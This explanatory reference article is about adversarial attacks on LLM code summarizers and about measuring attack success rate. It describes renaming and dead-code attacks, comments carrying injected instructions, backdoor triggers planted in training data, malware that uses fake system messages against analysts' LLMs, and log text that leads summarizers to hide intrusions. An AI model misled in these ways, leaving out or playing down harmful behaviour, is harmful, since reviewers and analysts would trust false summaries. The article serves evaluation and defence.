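# Adversarial attacks on LLM-based code summarizers and how attack success rate measures them

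## What code summarizers do and how an attacker can reach them

A code summarizer is a model that takes a program, or part of one, and describes what it does. The input may be source code a programmer wrote or decompiled code, which is source-like text that a tool reconstructs from an executable. The output ranges from one word to several paragraphs. An adversarial attack on a summarizer changes the program's text to make the description wrong without changing how the program runs. Researchers usually report how well an attack works as its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of programs summarized correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong afterwards.

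### The forms of the task

Early summarizers used hand-written rules and search statistics to pick words out of the code. Neural networks later treated summarization as translation from code into English. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) reports that large language models (LLMs) overtook both approaches from 2022 because they need only a written request to summarize code. The older neural models still matter here because researchers first developed many of the attacks against them.

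The shortest kind of summary is a function's name. *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code* (2016) introduced the task of predicting a short descriptive name from a function's contents alone, and called it "extreme" summarization. Scoring is easy because the name the programmer chose serves as the right answer. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted the task for LLMs by asking them to pick one word from a list. Their dataset had about 14,000 names, too many to fit in a GPT-3.5 prompt, so each prompt listed 500, including the correct one. They argue that the shorter list makes the task easier and the model harder to fool, so their attack success rates are a lower bound.

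The next step up is a one-sentence comment, called a docstring, which programmers often put at the top of a function. Public collections such as CodeSearchNet pair hundreds of thousands of functions with their docstrings, and a model trained on those pairs learns to write the docstring from the code. LLMs can also write longer explanations, with a list of features and a description of each input. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (Radosky and Polasek, 2026) treats code comments, reviews and commit messages (the notes that accompany a change) as separate tasks because their purposes differ. The distinction matters little to an attacker, since all three tasks start from code the attacker may have written.

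### Who relies on the summaries

Code summarizers have an obvious use in code review. A developer who wants to change a shared codebase opens a pull request, and colleagues decide whether to merge it. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers depend on the request's title and description to understand the change's purpose and scope, and research is shifting towards tools that write both automatically. GitHub's *Helping others review your changes* offers its Copilot assistant for this and tells authors to check the result carefully. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* that a good summary can expose a flaw in business logic, such as a coupon that customers can redeem several times. Automatic defect detectors miss such flaws because they lack the business context. If the summary omits the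 flaw, the reviewer may merge the change.

Documentation tools spread summaries to more readers. *Introducing Code Wiki* (Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google product that regenerates a repository's documentation after every change and uses it as the knowledge base for a chat agent. A false sentence in that documentation could reach people who never open the code.

Security analysts use summarizers on programs they have reason to distrust. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, surveyed 153 reverse engineers, people who work out what software does from its executable, who had all used LLMs in that work. Function summarization was the most popular feature, at 63.7%. The same team then watched 48 participants analyse two programs. LLM help raised novices' comprehension by about 98%, while experts gained almost nothing and the model's mistakes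 sometimes left them worse off. Novices, who gain the most from a summary, are presumably also the least able to notice a false one.

Other AI systems read summaries too. An AI agent typically chooses among external tools by their descriptions and never sees the code behind them, so a dishonest developer can get a tool chosen by writing a flattering description. In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose having an LLM write the descriptions from the code instead. The developer would no longer write the description but would still control the names and comments in the code. *Reversa* (2026), a framework that turns old software into specifications for AI agents, cites work by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed an LLM's understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily harm it in the same way.

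### Two kinds of information in one text

*Knowledge as Code* (2026) describes a program as a text with two readers, a machine that runs it and a human who recovers its meaning. *NatGen* (2022), a method for training code models, divides the text along the same lines into a formal channel, which compilers and interpreters use, and a natural channel of variable names and comments, which helps people. *DeCoMa* (2025), a method for finding watermarks in code datasets, makes the same division and also tracks strings (quoted text) in the natural channel.

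The two channels can disagree. *Scientific notations for the digital era* (2016) discusses a short Python procedure whose names all suggest multiplication but whose only operation is addition. The computer adds the numbers without reporting an error, because it uses names only to tell things apart. A careful human suspects a typo. Both readings are sensible, but a correct summary of what the program does must say that it adds.

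An invented function, `export_report`, will serve as the example for the whole reference:

```python
def export_report(db, path):
    rows = db.execute("SELECT id, created, total FROM report").fetchall()
    with open(path, "w", newline="") as f:
        csv.writer(f).writerows(rows)
    db.execute("DELETE FROM report WHERE created < date('now', '-30 days')")
    db.commit()
```

The function `export_report` copies every row of a database table into a file and then deletes from the database any rows older than 30 days. Its name describes only the copying, but a name-prediction benchmark would still mark it as correct. Anyone who relied on the name alone would lose data without knowing it.

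A behaviour-preserving change edits a program's text without changing what the program does when run. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that test models with such edits. Typical edits rename a variable, reorder statements that do not depend on each other, replace a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop or insert dead code, which is code that never runs. In `export_report`, `rows` can safely be renamed throughout, but `created` is the name of a database column, so the database would reject the query if it were renamed. Moving the deletion above the first query would also change the program's behaviour, because the old rows would be missing from the file.

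Strings are awkward because the program acts on some of them, such as the two database commands in the example, while a string that no statement uses informs only readers. Dead code is much like an unused string. Ye and colleagues describe a case without an attacker, in which a paper-search tool calls a shared helper that can filter by year, but the tool never passes it a year. A model that reads the helper may still report that the tool filters by year.

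An LLM receives all of this together. Farjana and colleagues write the process as

$$S = f_\theta(P(C; A))$$

where $C$ is the code, $A$ is the instruction along with any examples or other files, $P$ is the template that joins them into a prompt, $f_\theta$ is the model and $S$ is the summary. A compiler ignores comments. The LLM gets comments, names, strings and statements in one sequence of tokens, next to the user's request. The syntax shows which words are comments, but nothing obliges the model to give them less weight than the statements, or to treat an order inside a comment differently from an order the user typed.

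### What the attacker controls and what the attacker wants

*Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) describes two parties. One edits a program $x$ into $x'$ such that $\text{exec}(x') = \text{exec}(x)$, meaning both behave identically when run. The other gives $x'$ to an LLM and trusts the answer. The editor might publish the code openly, send it to a project as a pull request or commit it from inside a company. If the summarizer reads a whole repository, the editor can also reach it through a file next to the function. The paper also lists defensive uses of the same technique, such as hiding proprietary logic from automated scrapers.

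The attacker does not control the user's request. For executables, *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) limits the attacker to changing the file, and through it the strings, symbols and decompiled code that analysis tools extract. The attacker cannot change the analyst's instructions, the tools or the model provider. Tools that work correctly can therefore still pass on text the attacker wrote.

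Bernstein and colleagues also assume that the person using the summarizer does not run the program, because a test run could reveal the deletion whatever the summary claimed. For speed and cost, they assume that the model does not reason at length before answering, although they observed that their attack can work on reasoning models too. They require that a human be unlikely to notice the edit, which can be achieved by making a tiny change or by editing a codebase too large for anyone to read.

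An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate which edit would push the output furthest in a chosen direction. An attacker with black-box access can only submit programs and look at the answers. Without the weights, an attacker can still use a transfer attack, which means building the attack against one model and using it on another. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) describes a version in which the attacker queries the real model, trains an imitation on its answers, and works out the edits on the imitation. Zhang and colleagues took edits computed for a small, older model and tried them on commercial LLMs, which takes far fewer resources than optimizing against the LLMs directly.

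Yefet and colleagues also give the usual definition of the attacker's goal. Suppose a model $M$ gives the correct output $y$ for a program $P$. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks an equivalent program $P'$ for which $M(P') = y_{bad}$, a wrong output chosen in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output is enough, so the attacker needs only $M(P') \neq y$. These definitions are exact when the output is a single name. When the output is a paragraph of free text, the target is more often a property of the summary, such as not mentioning deletion, and someone has to judge whether a given summary has it.

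Summaries of `export_report` can go wrong in several ways:

| Result | Summary |
|---|---|
| Correct | Writes the report rows to a file, then deletes rows older than 30 days from the database. |
| Omission | Writes the report rows to a file. |
| Fabrication | Writes the report rows to an encrypted file, then deletes rows older than 30 days from the database. |
| Replacement | Checks a user's password and opens a session. |

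An omission leaves out real behaviour, and a fabrication adds behaviour the code does not have. A replacement does both by describing a different program. An omission is probably the most useful to someone hiding the deletion, because every statement in the summary is true and a reader who glances at the first lines of the code will see that they match it.

These errors can occur without an attack. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found, with no adversary involved, descriptions that understated the scope of a change and others that claimed changes the agent had never made. Only 1.7% of the pull requests had serious mismatches, but a summarizer that makes such mistakes without an attack will also make some on attacked programs. Any measurement of an attack therefore has to start with how the model summarizes the unmodified program.

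### Four routes to a false summary

The oldest attacks change names or add code that does nothing. In one example, an older model had correctly labelled a function "sort". Yefet and colleagues changed the label to "contains" by renaming one variable, or to "escape" by adding one unused variable. In `export_report`, an attacker might rename `rows` to something that suggests encryption, or add an encryption step in a branch that never runs.

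An attacker can use familiar-looking code to exploit a model's tendency to recognize a common algorithm and describe the standard version without checking the details. Bernstein and colleagues plant a small error in such an algorithm and make a later condition depend on its result. The program always takes one branch, but the model predicts the other, so the summary can omit a deletion controlled by that condition.

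A false comment, such as one that describes the deletion as a backup, can mislead the model if it treats the comment as evidence about the code. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction, for instance to leave database operations out of the summary. Malware authors already try prompt injection. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that carries 38 fake system messages, which are meant to make an analyst's LLM abandon or refuse the analysis rather than produce a particular false summary.

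An attacker who poisons training data must act before the model is trained. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the attacker takes a function that reverses a string, adds a line of dead code as a backdoor trigger, and replaces the docstring with a sentence about safely loading training data. A model trained on enough functions altered this way summarizes ordinary programs normally but tends to produce the attacker's sentence for any program that contains the trigger.

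## How attack success rate is calculated and read against clean accuracy

To calculate an ASR, researchers first run the summarizer on a set of unmodified test programs, $S$. The programs that model $M$ summarizes correctly form a smaller set, $S_M$, and clean accuracy is $|S_M|/|S|$. The researchers then apply the attack to every program in $S_M$. With $S_M^{adv}$ standing for the edited programs, Zhang and colleagues write the rate as

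$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{Wrong}(S_M^{adv})}{|S_M|}$$

Programs outside $S_M$ do not count, because the model gave no correct answer for the attack to spoil. Suppose a model summarizes 60 of 100 programs correctly and an attack spoils 15 of those. The ASR is 15/60, or 25%. Counting all 55 wrong answers would credit the attack with 40 mistakes the model was already making. Srikant, Liu and colleagues, who created the attack that Zhang and colleagues later used, give the same reason in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (2021) for attacking only programs that their model had named correctly.

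Accuracy under attack has a different denominator. It is the share of all the programs in $S$ that the model still summarizes correctly, which in the example is 45 of 100. If every program the model misread before the attack stays misread, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of originally correct summaries that an attack makes wrong. Multiplying clean accuracy by (1 − ASR) gives a minimum for accuracy under attack, because an edit occasionally turns a wrong summary into a right one. Someone deciding whether to rely on a summarizer needs accuracy under attack, because a summary that was wrong before the attack misleads a reader just as much as one the attack made wrong.

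### A transfer experiment from 2023

Zhang, Wang and colleagues first described a transfer experiment in 2023 and published the final version in *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2024). The LLMs they tested are long out of date, so the results are historical. The experiment is still a useful worked example because the published percentages are detailed enough to convert back into counts.

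The team randomly drew 1,000 Python functions, the set $S$, from 2,800 that a small neural network with 48 million parameters had named correctly. The attack used the small network's weights to choose edits at up to five places in each function. The team then gave the original and edited functions to five LLMs. Each prompt contained the list of 500 names and a few solved examples. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero.

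The clean accuracy and ASR columns below are reported figures. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming that any program the model misread before the attack was also misread after it.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Correct answers lost | ASR | 95% interval for ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 141 of 670 | 21.04% | 18.1–24.3% | 52.9% |
| Claude 2 | 59.6% | 137 of 596 | 22.99% | 19.8–26.5% | 45.9% |
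| Claude Instant 1 | 47.4% | 119 of 474 | 25.11% | 21.4–29.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 179 of 607 | 29.49% | 26.0–33.2% | 42.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.0% | 48 of 90 | 53.33% | 43.1–63.3% | 4.2% |
| Small network | 100% | about 448 of 1,000 | 44.76% | – | about 55% |

The models rank differently depending on which measure is used. Claude Instant 1 has a lower ASR than GPT-3.5, but it summarized fewer of the attacked programs correctly because it had fewer correct answers to start with. CodeLlama has by far the highest ASR, at 53%, but lost the fewest correct answers. It was right only 9% of the time, so its ASR mostly reflects its inability to do the task. The team also warns readers to take CodeLlama's results "with a grain of salt", because it tended to write long explanations when asked for one word, and they counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it.

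The small network is the odd case. The attack used its own weights and spoiled almost 45% of its answers, but it still kept about 55%, which is more than GPT-4 kept. The reason is that $S$ contains only functions the small network had named correctly, so its clean accuracy is 100% by construction. On the full dataset it was right about 25% of the time. If the same ASR held there, its accuracy under attack would be about 14%. (The figure of 44.76% also cannot be a share of exactly 1,000 programs, and neither version of the paper explains why.)

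The choice of $S$ affects the LLM results too. A small network can probably name a function only when the words in the code reveal the name, so the 1,000 functions may be ones where names matter more than usual. The strict scoring also counted a reasonable synonym elsewhere on the list as an error. The LLMs received the functions without indentation, because the small network needed them in that form. None of this biases the comparison between original and edited code in an obvious direction, but GPT-4's 67% is a poor estimate of how often it could describe ordinary code correctly.

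The table uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, to show how much the ASR might have differed if the team had drawn a different 1,000 functions of the same kind. GPT-4's interval overlaps most of Claude 2's, so the results don't support calling either model more robust. CodeLlama's interval is 20 points wide because its ASR is calculated from only 90 programs, so low clean accuracy makes an ASR less certain as well as less meaningful.

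### When the model may decline to answer

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know". GPT-3.5's ASR fell from 29.49% to 6.43%, which looks like a very effective defence until the other answers are counted:

| GPT-3.5 on the 607 attacked programs | Without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 428 (70.5%) | 63 (10.4%) |
| Wrong | 179 (29.5%) | 39 (6.4%) |
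| "I don't know" | – | 505 (83.2%) |

The formula counts only wrong answers as successful attacks, so an abstention counts as a failed one. If any loss of a correct answer counted as a success, the ASR would be 89.6%. With the option to abstain, GPT-3.5 also declined to summarize 27.8% of the unmodified programs, and its clean accuracy fell from 60.7% to 40.6%. The team still calculated the ASR over the original 607 programs, so some of the abstentions that lowered it may have been on programs GPT-3.5 would now decline to summarize even unedited.

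Whether a refusal should count as a successful attack depends on what the attacker wants. Someone hiding the deletion in `export_report` needs the model to give the reviewer a confident summary of the copying, because "I don't know" might prompt the reviewer to read the code. A malware author may be happy with no analysis at all. *Acoda* (2026) describes a tool for people who want to keep LLMs from analysing their code, and treats refusal as one of the desired results. It reports the refusal rate separately, and GPT-4o refused in over 40% of cases. Reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately, for both original and attacked programs, lets readers apply whichever definition of success they need.

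### Answers that change without an attack

Many models do not give the same answer every time. This inflates ASR in a way that is easy to miss, because researchers select the programs a model got right on one attempt and then test it again. Suppose the model summarizes program $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$. If the researchers run it twice on the same unmodified programs, the expected share of first-time successes that fail the second time is roughly

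$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Two models with the same 80% clean accuracy can have different "ASRs" even without an attack. A model that is right 80% of the time on every program would have an "ASR" of 20%, while a model that is always right on 80% of programs and always wrong on the rest would have an "ASR" of 0%.

A temperature of zero reduces this variation, but Zhang and colleagues still noticed some randomness. Their abstention test gives a rough idea of how much small changes in the prompt matter. GPT-4 never abstained, yet its clean accuracy fell from 67% to 64.5% when the prompt offered that option. It must have lost at least 25 of its 670 correct answers, or 3.7%, with no change to the code. Its ASR rose from 21.04% to 22.09%.

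*Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of tools that revise code automatically, deals with the problem by generating 10 revisions of each original program and keeping the program if at least one is correct. It then applies the same test to the edited versions. Treating both sides alike is an improvement but does not remove the noise. A tool with a 10% chance of success per attempt passes the first test 65% of the time, and would then fail the second 35% of the time even if the program were unchanged. Running the unmodified programs twice and reporting how many answers change would measure the noise directly.

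It also helps to count the wrong answers that become correct under attack. ASR counts only the correct answers that become wrong, so on its own it can make an attack look effective when there is no evidence that it was. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether false comments stop models from finding a security flaw, which is a different task from summarization, but it reports the paired counts that most studies omit. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found the flaw in 53 of 100 programs without comments. With comments meant to hide the flaws, it missed 12 of those 53 and found 17 that it had missed before. The ASR is 12/53, or 22.6%, which is close to GPT-4's in the transfer experiment. But the number of flaws found rose from 53 to 58, and a paired statistical test found no evidence of an effect in either direction.

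Zhang and colleagues do not report how their edits affected the 330 programs that GPT-4 had misread. If GPT-4 read some of these correctly after the edits, those gains would offset some of the 141 losses, and its true accuracy under attack would be above 52.9%.

A benign control tests whether the attack did the damage or whether any edit of that size would have. Srikant and colleagues made random edits to the programs their small model had named correctly, and the ASR was 0%. Their best attack reached 30.25% with one edit, so in that case nearly all the effect came from choosing the edit well. In *A Small Leak Sinks All*, Li and Tang (2025) found that random edits had a much larger effect on three small code models. When the task was to identify a program's author, random choices among their inert insertions gave an average ASR of 16.9%, about two thirds of the 25.9% for their guided attack.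 On defect detection, random choices averaged 11.5%, about half of the guided attack's 23.6%.

Random edits can cause none of the damage or most of it, depending on the model, so a control on one model is weak evidence about another. Zhang and colleagues report no random-edit control for the LLMs. Their ASR of 21% for GPT-4 therefore combines the effects of choosing edits to mislead, having up to five odd edits in the code, and ordinary variation in the answers. Thornton used neutral comments as a control for hostile ones. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws with neutral comments and 94% with hostile ones, so the hostile wording made almost no difference to that model.

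### How many edits and attempts the attacker gets

Attacks usually succeed more often when they can edit more of the program. In experiments by Srikant and colleagues, the best attack's ASR rose from about 30% with one edit to 52% with five and about 60% with twenty. Zhang and colleagues later tested an attack in which an LLM wrote the inserted text. Allowing five inserted print statements instead of one raised its ASR from 40.69% to 50.91% on GPT-3.5 and from 18.66% to 21.94% on GPT-4.

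The number of attempts can matter even more. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%. The numbers come from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which studies ASR in jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with a harmful request. It examines a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the rival generated only one, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

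Repeating each plain request 50 times at a high temperature produced at least one harmful response for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, which judged success slightly differently, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%. Any attack that gets many attempts should therefore have to beat plain repetition. For a code summarizer, the equivalent is to request $K$ summaries of each unmodified program and count how many programs get at least one wrong summary.

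The transfer experiment allowed one edited version of each program and one answer. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that submits many edited versions to the target model, keeps the edits that hurt it most, and stops at the first success. On models that detect vulnerabilities, the attack reached an ASR of about 98%, but the models' clean accuracy was only about 64% on a yes-or-no question. Many of their correct answers may have been close to guesses, which a long search can easily change. One of the models, CodeBERT, classified 1,742 of 2,732 functions correctly before the attack, and only about 20 of those answers stayed correct after it. The weakness of the model and the number of attempts probably both contributed to the high ASR.

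The number of attempts to allow when measuring attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker's access to the summarizer. An attacker who sends a pull request to a project with an unknown summarizer gets roughly one attempt. An attacker who can run the same summarizer privately can test edited versions until one works and submit only that one. A study should state how many attempts it allowed and, ideally, show how ASR grows with them.

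A study that tries several kinds of attack must also choose whether to report their average ASR or how often at least one of them succeeds. Suppose that renaming, dead code and false comments each spoil 20% of a model's correct summaries. The average ASR is 20% whether or not they spoil the same programs. But an attacker who can choose the best attack for each program succeeds on 60% if each attack spoils different programs, and on only 20% if they all spoil the same ones.

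Averaging over models can also understate an attacker's chances. In Thornton's main test, hostile comments caused 14 new misses among five commercial models, or about 3% of the flaws those models had found. The misses fell on 11 different programs out of 100, so an attacker who needed any one of the five models to fail would have had a better chance than the average suggests.

### Which programs go into the count

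$S_M$ is different for every model. GPT-4's 670 programs and CodeLlama's 90 may not be equally hard, so part of the difference between their ASRs may come from the programs. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), which studies attacks on code generation, avoids this by scoring four models only on the cases that all of them handled correctly without an attack. This makes the comparison fairer, but only 33 cases qualified. A study with enough data could report ASR on both each model's own $S_M$ and the shared cases.

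That study also tested only the attacks that had worked on the source model, and counted a transfer as successful if any of them worked on the target. Zhang and colleagues tested every edited program, including the roughly 55% that had not fooled the small network. Their 21% for GPT-4 is therefore the success rate across all edited programs. The rate among only those that had fooled the small network could well be higher, but they do not report it.

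Choosing cases after seeing the results can produce almost any rate. A researcher who tries ten edits per program and reports only the most damaging one has in effect given the attacker ten attempts. Selection can mislead even when the researcher hasn't seen the results. Thornton applied his most elaborate comments to the first 30 of his 100 programs, which were easier than the rest. Without comments, the commercial models had found 98% of the flaws in those 30, compared with 90.5% in the other 70. The models seemed to find 2 to 11 percentage points more flaws with the elaborate comments than on the uncommented code, but almost all of this improvement disappeared when the same 30 programs were compared with and without comments.

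### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing ASRs. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and the measurements must be accurate enough to show a real difference. The literature on code models often fails the first condition because "attack success rate" has several meanings:

| Study | What counts as a success | Programs counted |
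|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The one-word name is wrong | Those the model named correctly |
| Srikant and colleagues | Each wrong word in the predicted name counts separately | Those the model named entirely correctly |
| Duan and colleagues, for summaries | The summary shares no four-word sequence with the reference | Those whose summary shared at least one |
| Li and Tang, for LLMs | The model says that the original and edited code behave differently | All pairs tested |

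Srikant and colleagues would count changing the predicted name `export_report` to `export_file` as half a success, while a count of whole names would make it a full one. Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful when BLEU-4, a word-overlap score, falls to zero. This measure follows earlier work and allows comparison with it, but a correct summary in different words can count as a successful attack.

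Li and Tang define attack success rate (ASR) in two ways. For small models, they use the standard formula. For LLMs, they define it as one minus precision, but their published figures equal the share of equivalent program pairs that the LLM called different. They report an ASR of up to 64.56% for CodeLlama. They do not report how often CodeLlama would call two copies of the same unedited program different, so this figure can't be compared with clean accuracy and could partly reflect mistakes the model would often make without an attack.

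The second condition matters most when a person or an LLM judge decides whether an answer is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured ASRs are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each model. Using one-word names avoids this problem but counts synonyms as errors.

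No one appears to have repeated the transfer experiment on current models. The closest recent studies test related tasks. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) found that changes to identifiers mislead code search models and that the attack carries over to LLMs that retrieve code from a repository. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of short programs. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.24% of the original programs and about 76.4% after either renaming or other behaviour-preserving changes.

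With clean accuracy that high, very few wrong answers could become right after the changes and offset the right answers that became wrong, so the implied ASR must lie between 23% and 24%. The similarity to GPT-4's 21% in 2023 is probably a coincidence. Predicting an exact output requires getting every step right, whereas a model can misunderstand several steps and still get a one-word name right. The changes were also not designed to fool any particular model. The result shows that a model can be almost perfect on unmodified code and still depend on how the code is written, but the ASR of a current model on the original summarization task remains unknown.

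## Deciding whether a free-text summary has been steered

Researchers need a yes-or-no verdict on each summary before they can calculate an ASR. Unlike a one-word name, a sentence or paragraph can be partly right, or right in unexpected words, so researchers need a scoring rule to reach that verdict. The same attack can have different ASRs under different rules.

Suppose a model summarized `export_report` as "Writes the report rows to a file, then deletes rows older than 30 days from the database." Four attacks then produced the summaries below. The first is correct but worded differently, and the other three are the false summaries from earlier. The scores compare each summary with the original, out of 100.

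| Summary after the attack | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Contains "delete" | Checked against the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports the table as CSV and purges entries over 30 days old. | 0 | 21 | No | Correct |
| Writes the report rows to a file. | 24 | 58 | No | Deletion missing |
| Writes the report rows to an encrypted file, then deletes rows older than 30 days from the database. | 78 | 91 | Yes | Encryption invented |
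| Checks a user's password and opens a session. | 0 | 8 | No | Wrong program |

### Word overlap

BLEU and ROUGE compare a summary with a reference, which is usually the comment a developer wrote for the function. BLEU-4 takes the share of the summary's words that also appear in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)\times(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

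Here $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the shares, and $r$ and $c$ are the word counts of the reference and the summary. The exponential term penalizes a summary that is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, the score is $2L/(r+c)$.

Every word of the summary with the omission appears in the reference in the right order, so only the length penalty lowers its BLEU score. The summary with the fabrication scores even higher because it differs from the reference by two words. The correct rewording scores zero, as does a description of a different program.

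Calculating an attack success rate (ASR) also requires a threshold for success. Duan and colleagues' rule that BLEU-4 must fall to zero would count the correct rewording as a successful attack and both the omission and the fabrication as failures. If the score must instead fall by at least half, the omission counts as a success under BLEU but not under ROUGE-L. With BLEU, this second threshold gives an ASR of three in four, which matches the true rate, but it wrongly counts the correct rewording as a success and the fabrication as a failure.

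Omissions are harder to catch in longer summaries. A full summary might read, "Reads the id, creation date and total of every row in the report table, writes them to a CSV file at the given path and deletes rows older than 30 days." A version that leaves out the deletion still scores 71 on BLEU-4 and 86 on ROUGE-L against the full one, because the deletion takes up few of its words.

The reference summary can also be wrong. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, warn that comments taken from software repositories may be of low quality. If the developer of `export_report` had written only "Writes the report rows to a file", the summary with the omission would score 100 on BLEU-4 and the full, correct summary would score 35.

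Word overlap is still the usual measure. Farjana and colleagues found it in 22 of the 29 studies they reviewed, while 14 used human or LLM judges. The choice of measure can reverse a result even without an attack. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter model with a method that supplied a graph of the program's structure. Fine-tuning scored higher on ROUGE-L (23.5 to 20.1), but an LLM judge rated the graph method higher (3.23 to 2.83 out of 4). The paper's renaming test used the judge instead of ROUGE.

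### Similarity of meaning

Other measures turn each text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and calculate how close the vectors are. BERTScore compares individual words, and Sentence-BERT compares whole sentences. Such a measure should place "purges" close to "deletes", so it would probably score the correct rewording well above the password summary.

BERTScore is less suited to finding one false detail in an otherwise accurate summary. In the results of Chen and colleagues, the weakest model had a judge score of 1.63 out of 4 and a BERTScore of 79.1, while the best had 3.23 and 86.6. The judge score nearly doubled, but BERTScore rose by less than eight points. Adding the word "encrypted" to a good summary would presumably change BERTScore much less, perhaps no more than a harmless rewording would.

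A newer measure, SIDE, compares the summary with the code and needs no reference. That avoids the problem of bad comments, but an attack that edits the code could change the score even if the summary stayed the same. Farjana and colleagues found SIDE in only two of their 29 studies.

### Chosen words

A keyword rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to repeat, and some work on decompiled programs uses one. For `export_report`, the rule might require the word "delete". It would catch a summary that omits the deletion, but it would also reject the correct summary that says "purges". A list of synonyms would fix that, but the rule would still accept "Writes the report rows to a file and deletes temporary data", which omits the loss of real records.

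The rule can also look for a false reassurance, such as "read-only" or "safe". A study of security logs suggests that this check could miss many steered summaries. Logs record events such as web requests, so they can contain text that an intruder wrote. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o mini summarize synthetic logs, including 120 in each test that recorded an intrusion. In one attack, the intruder's text imitated the end of the log and added a harmless verdict. With no defence in place, 0% of the summaries gave an explicit benign label, but 96% left out the intrusion, downplayed it or concluded that no action was needed.

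This 96% is a share of all 120 malicious logs, not just those the model had first summarized correctly, so it is not an ASR in the usual sense. Another result partly makes up for this, because none of the summaries hid the intrusion when the inserted text was made to look encoded. The high rate therefore probably came from the content of the inserted text. The figure of 0% is harder to interpret, because in the one successful example that Pandey and Bhujang print, the log entry "has been classified as benign", which looks like an explicit label. They may have defined a label more narrowly than a reader would.

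The gap also appeared with a different attack, in which the inserted text was written as if it came from a security team. Of those summaries, 7% contained explicit labels and 49% hid or played down the intrusion. Limiting the model to fixed summary templates cut the 96% to 38% and left the explicit labels at 0%.

The result comes from one small model and a different kind of text, so the percentages may not carry over to code. Code summaries can probably fail in the same way, because a summary of `export_report` can also hide the deletion without calling the function safe. A keyword test for code should therefore look for the behaviour the summary ought to mention, and a person or a judge should still read the summaries that pass.

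### Judges and checklists

An LLM judge reads the code and the summary and gives a verdict or a score. Its instructions determine which errors count. Crupi and colleagues asked for separate scores from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and readability. They defined content adequacy as how fully the summary covers what a reader could infer from the code. The summary with the omission should lose marks for content adequacy, but the one with the invented encryption might not, because it mentions both the copying and the deletion. A strict judge might mark the encryption as unnecessary information under conciseness.

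Other judges combine everything into one score. *ReFEree* (2026), which presents a method for checking code summaries against the facts, compares it with a prompt that asks for a single factual consistency score from 1 to 5. A score of 3 could mean that the summary omits a deletion the code performs or that it invents a feature. Researchers must also decide whether a 3 counts as correct. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the judge gave 2 out of 4 to summaries that missed the function's crucial condition and 3 out of 4 to one that included it, so a pass mark of 2 would accept them all.

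A checklist avoids much of this. Before the attack, someone lists what the program does, ideally after running it. For `export_report`, the list would include writing the table's rows to a file and deleting rows older than 30 days. A person or an LLM then marks each item as present, missing or contradicted in the summary, and lists any claim the code does not support. The omission has one missing item, the fabrication has one unsupported claim, and the correct rewording passes.

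Published judges already contain parts of this design. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) has its judge list missing details and contradictions in separate fields, although the judge compares two summaries with each other. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives a judge of financial summaries a list of key facts and ten types of error. The judge counts only claims that the source contradicts or does not support as errors, so a summary that left out a whole fact could pass. A code checklist using this definition would miss the omission in `export_report`.

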